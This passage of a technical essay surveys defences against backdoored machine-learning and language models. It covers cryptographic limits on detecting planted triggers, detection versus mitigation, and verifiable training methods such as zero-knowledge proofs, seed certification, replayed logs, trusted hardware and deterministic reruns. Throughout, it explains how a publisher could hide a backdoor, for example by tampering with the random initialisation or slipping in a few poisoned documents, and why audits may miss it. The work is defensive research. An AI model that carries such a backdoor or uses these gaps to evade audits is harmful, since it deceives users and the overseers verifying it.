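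A language model with 10 billion weights would generally have a VC dimension of at least that order. A backdoor protected by a 128-bit secret affects so few inputs that their share, ε, is negligible even compared with the reciprocal of that dimension, so a defender with unlimited computing power would easily win. But the defender would have to reconstruct the whole model from the model's outputs several times to check one prompt.

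Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders with limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defender can protect it by the same relearning strategy. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn, so the reverse isn't true. Their natural example is small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. When inputs are evenly spread, the defense takes only as long as running the tree once.

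A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the original tree has 1,000 possible end points, and the planted tree differs from it on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs. If the trigger reaches an end point after *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the planted one, the two trees disagree on every input with the same answers to those questions. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs, so *a* + *b* must be at least 60. A random input has less than a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more questions in the original tree, so the trigger almost always needs more than 30 in the planted tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs more than 30 questions, with very few false alarms.

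At the other extreme, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation and puncturable pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function's outputs look random to anyone without its key. If the function is puncturable, the key's owner can make a reduced key that works on every input but one and reveals nothing about the missing output. The attacker obfuscates a program that computes such a function and changes its answer at the trigger. The defender can't tell whether the program's answer at the trigger is the original or its opposite.

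Language models fall somewhere between the trees and the circuits. A large enough network can imitate any small circuit, so the negative result also applies to the class of all large networks. But the hard cases in the proof are obfuscated programs, which publishers don't release. It remains open whether an efficient defender could protect networks produced by ordinary training. The result for trees suggests that such a defender would study how the model reached its answer, but nobody can yet follow a language model's computation as easily as a tree's. The game's random trigger is also a poor match for language models, because an attacker usually chooses the prompt. The game doesn't cover a passphrase that no ordinary prompt would contain, although a defender might notice the passphrase because it is unusual.

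### Raising an alarm or giving a better answer

A defence that works while the model is in use can flag a bad input or answer it correctly. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two. In its setting, a trainer produces a model, and an attacker studies it and submits inputs. Detection succeeds if the model's answer is right or the trainer flags the input. Mitigation has the same success condition, except that the trainer may replace the model's answer with a new one. Both must rarely flag ordinary inputs.

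A classification task can be defended by detection exactly when it can be defended by mitigation. Someone with a detector can return the model's own answer along with the detector's verdict, which counts as mitigation. Someone with a mitigator can compare its answer with the model's and raise an alarm if they differ, because each input has only one right label and at least one of the answers must be wrong.

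This second argument fails for generative tasks, which have many acceptable answers. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this kind that has a mitigator but provably no detector, under strong cryptographic assumptions. The assumptions include a form of fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each question in the task has a difficulty level. A correct answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher, and answering questions up to level k takes about k training examples.

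Suppose the trainer used a million examples. The attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each answer back to the model as the next question. After about 2,000 rounds, the questions are too hard for the model. The attacker then submits a hard question in encrypted form. Half of all ordinary questions are also encrypted, so a detector can't tell that this one is unusually difficult, even with far more examples than the trainer used. A mitigator with roughly 1,000 extra examples can work on the encrypted question without knowing its difficulty and produce a valid answer.

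The theorem doesn't apply directly to backdoors, because Gluch and Goldwasser assume that the trainer is honest. In their setting the trainer also runs the defence, which wouldn't reassure someone who distrusts the publisher. They note that even for classification, the equivalence between detection and mitigation may fail when the trainer is malicious. The task they use is also artificial, so the result shows only that this equivalence doesn't always hold for generative models.

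The difficulty with comparing answers carries over to language models. A bank could run two loan classifiers from unrelated companies and send every disagreement to a human. A trigger for one would be unlikely to work on the other, so Snoogle's customers would be caught. But two language models without backdoors would almost always write different programs for the same request, so a software company using this method would flag nearly every request. It would need a way to judge whether each program was acceptable by itself. Running tests would catch wrong results but could easily miss a deliberate security hole.

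A later version of the paper builds a similar task in which computing time is the limited resource. No fixed model withstands attack on this task, but a defender who does extra computation after seeing the question can answer it. The defender in the proof does this extra work with a separate, trusted computation, not with the published model. The result therefore doesn't support letting a suspect language model reason for longer as a defence, because that reasoning still runs on the suspect weights.

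## Verifying how the weights were made

If a publisher could prove how it trained a model, users would not have to search the weights or filter every input. Cryptographers know how to prove that a computer ran a program correctly, and Goldwasser and colleagues considered using such proofs against backdoors. In verifiable delegation of learning, a client fixes a training algorithm and a data set, and a service provider returns the trained model with a proof that it used both. The client accepts an honest provider's proof and almost always rejects a dishonest provider's, and checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the training.

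### How a proof of training works

The trainer first commits to the data and the starting weights by publishing a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. The proof must then cover every training step, which consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how a method called sumcheck proves the value of such a sum to a verifier who never adds it up. For 4,096 terms, it works roughly as follows.

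1. The trainer claims that the terms add up to v.
2. The trainer sends a short polynomial g that describes the two halves of the sum. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = v.
3. The verifier picks a random number r, and g(r) becomes the new total to prove, over half as many terms.
4. After 12 rounds one term remains, which the verifier checks against the commitments.

A trainer who lied about v has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so if r is drawn from about 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, the lie almost certainly leads to another false total, which the final check exposes. For functions that are not sums of products, the trainer shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. A zero-knowledge proof does all this while keeping the training data secret.

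### Certifying the random numbers

A proof like this can be valid for a backdoored model. It establishes that, for some list of random numbers r,

Train(D; r) = h,

where D is the data and h is the released model. To plant the Fourier backdoor, the trainer tampers only with r. A normal distribution can produce any list of numbers, so the planted first layer is a possible result of honest sampling, though an absurdly unlikely one. The equation therefore holds. Publishing r doesn't expose the backdoor either, as Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out.

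Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies:

- the verifier supplies the random numbers;
- the trainer proves that it sampled them properly;
- several servers, not all of them dishonest, generate them jointly.

The first remedy is the simplest, but the verifier has to be involved before training starts, so someone who downloads a finished model can't use it.

To show that the first layer was generated randomly, the trainer could expand a short seed with a standard cryptographic generator and prove that the layer is the result. Trying many seeds would not let a dishonest trainer produce a Fourier backdoor. In the model that Collins and colleagues built, each of 1,200 rows had to fall within 0.001 of a half-integer, which for any given key would happen by chance in about one in 10³²⁰⁰ seeds. The generator must be a public standard, because a trainer who designed it could build the pattern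 into its output.

In the third remedy, each server picks a random string and publishes a hash of it. Once all the hashes are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them bitwise into a seed. The dishonest servers had to fix their strings before seeing the honest one's, so one honest server is enough to make the seed random. A dishonest server could still block an unfavorable seed by refusing to reveal its string, so the others must treat a refusal as cheating.

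Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, also warn that a trainer who picks the seed can bias a correctly trained model. For convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor local solution, they instead prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one. Such a proof would not expose the Fourier backdoor. Training the last layer can be a convex problem, but that problem takes the planted first layer as given, so the proof would show only that the last layer is close to the best possible one for the planted features.

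### What proofs of training cost

Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that producing a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The figures that Xia and colleagues collected in November 2026 support this. The largest model in their list with a proved training step has 13 billion weights, and that step used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step took between 122 and 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proofs that cover changes to every weight are harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training iteration of VGG-11, an older image classifier.

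Proofs are slow partly because they use exact arithmetic on numbers up to 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, this took 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the prover had to handle one layer at a time to fit the work on one chip.

Public training figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B give an idea of how much a proof could cost. The run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 chips and cost roughly $60 million to $120 million. If proving a run costs a thousand times as much as training, a proof for a $100 million run would cost $100 billion. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times, which would bring the cost of that proof to $50 trillion.

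Their own design, published in June 2026, avoids proving every operation:

1. The trainer commits to the architecture, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips publish hashes of intermediate results, and a device that the auditor trusts records the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks steps and entries at random, and the trainer proves that those entries are correct.

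If an error affects at least 1 percent of entries, an auditor who checks 4,605 random entries has at most about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing it, since 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰. The designers estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B and that a working version is about three years away.

Nobody has built the system, and its designers list 13 open problems. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning after pre-training, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the best-known Chinese open-weight models, are both mixture-of-experts models. A commitment to the starting weights shows only that the trainer did not change them later, so the design would still need one of the three remedies for randomness.

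Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished model predicts a chosen text, which takes less computation. The auditor chooses the text after the trainer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. The proof helps when the weights are secret, but an auditor can run the model directly when they are public. A backdoored model would score as well as a clean one.

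### Checking a training log

A verifier who is allowed to see the data does not need cryptographic proofs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the trainer provides a transcript containing the data, the code and the weights saved during training. The verifier reruns a few segments and applies tests that take less computation to the rest. One of these tests works because a model briefly fits examples unusually well just after training on them. In the paper's experiments, the checks added as little as 1.3 percent to the computation.

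A publisher could train a backdoored model in secret, then claim that its weights were the random starting point of a short, innocent training run. Every step of that run would pass inspection. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues use a seed derived from the data set to fix the starting weights and the order of the data. The publisher could still get a new seed by changing one document, but could not find one that produces the weights it had already trained.

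They admit that a verifier who reruns only a small part of the training will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples. Suppose an auditor reruns each step with probability p and the publisher cheated on k steps. The auditor catches at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 1 percent, the chance of detection is 99 percent for 500 dishonest steps but only 1 percent for a single one. A backdoor may need very few dishonest steps, since 250 poisoned documents were enough in the experiments described earlier, and one step of a large run processes more text than that. It isn't clear that a model would learn a backdoor in one step. Later training might also remove the backdoor, but the publisher could avoid this by putting the dishonest steps at the end.

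*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that makes dishonest training steps harder to hide. It records a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every update, so the trainer can't secretly change them between steps, and it replays about 1 percent of updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19 percent slower. The software detected harmful amounts of undeclared data almost every time, but the tests spread that data evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random checks. The fast version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, which is a strong assumption if the publisher has time, money and a reason to cheat.

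Rerunning can also take a long time. In one test from *ReplayAudit* (2026), the verifier spent about 145 seconds checking a fine-tuning run that had taken 363 seconds. The trainer must not know which steps will be checked until it has committed to the log, so *SciCheck* (2026) chooses them with random numbers generated after that point. It also cites attacks that forge a passing log with less computation than honest training.

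### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and then sign a measurement of the software they loaded. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on one machine with eight chips. Training models of about 41 and 43 billion weights was 10 to 13 percent slower in protected mode, because the chips encrypt the data they exchange. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that specialises in this technology, and they did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. They also did not measure traffic between machines, which a run on 16,384 chips would need.

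The signature identifies the program, but an auditor still has to know what the program does and what data it read. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult when the publisher and the user are in rival countries.

Protected hardware could also certify random numbers. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a small protected program generates the numbers, keeps the model's state, and spot-checks the heavy calculations that ordinary chips do outside the protected area. The system was meant to prove that training protected people's privacy, but the same arrangement would suit the second remedy.

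No method has yet been tested on a training run close to frontier size:

| Method | Largest model | What the test covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion weights | One LoRA step | About 1,000 times the step |
| Log with replay (*ReplayAudit*) | 7 billion | A short LoRA run | Checking took 40% as long as training |
| Log with fingerprints (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Pre-training on two chips | Up to 19% more time |
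| Protected hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion | Speed on eight chips | 10–13% slower |
| Sampled proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 405 billion | Nothing yet | 2–10%, estimated |

### Rerunning a public training run

Some developers, including those behind OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, publish their data and code as well as their weights. Outsiders still can't check these runs exactly, because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 0.4 from (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.4, but 0 from 1,000 + (−1,000 + 0.4), since it rounds −999.6 to −1,000. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so their results diverge. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found such differences between three types of chip even with the same software and seed. An auditor must therefore accept small discrepancies, and a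 dishonest publisher could hide small changes among them.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the discrepancies by making every chip calculate in the same order. Their model has 1.61 billion weights and learned from about 400 billion tokens. They released the data, the code, a hash for every step and the full weights after every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun part of the pre-training on a single computer and should get exactly the published result, so one mismatch would show that the record is false.

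Training this way cost about five times as much as with optimised software. At the speeds they report, one of their chips would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay the whole run. If about 810 volunteers each replayed 100 steps, they could finish in roughly a day. They would have to replay nearly every segment, because if they replayed only a tenth, a publisher who had cheated in one segment would escape detection nine times out of ten. Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 10,000 times as much computation, so volunteers could not replay a run of that size.

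A complete replay would rule out secret edits to the weights and undeclared training data. It would also make planted random numbers very hard to hide, because the starting weights come from a seed. The auditor would still have to trust the replay software, which Gensyn, Donaghy and colleagues' company, describes as proprietary. Any later fine-tuning would need its own record.

The only place left to hide a backdoor would be the published data. A few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find among hundreds of billions of tokens, but the auditor would at least have them, and Kaneko's method for reconstructing a trigger rule needs such examples.

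### When the publisher chooses the training

Goldwasser and colleagues concede that verifiable delegation works only when the provider supplies nothing but computing power. If the bank wrote its own training program, chose its own loan records and certified the random numbers, a proof from Snoogle would rule out both the signature check and the Fourier key. But the bank hired Snoogle because it lacked the expertise to do these things itself. If Snoogle chose the method and the data, the proof would show only that Snoogle's program had run on Snoogle's data. The proof would still be valid if the program added a signature check at the end or the data included poisoned examples.

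Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it to future work. Everyone who downloads a language model faces it. Even a flawless proof that the publisher followed its own training recipe would reassure users only if they could also read the recipe and judge whether it plants a backdoor.
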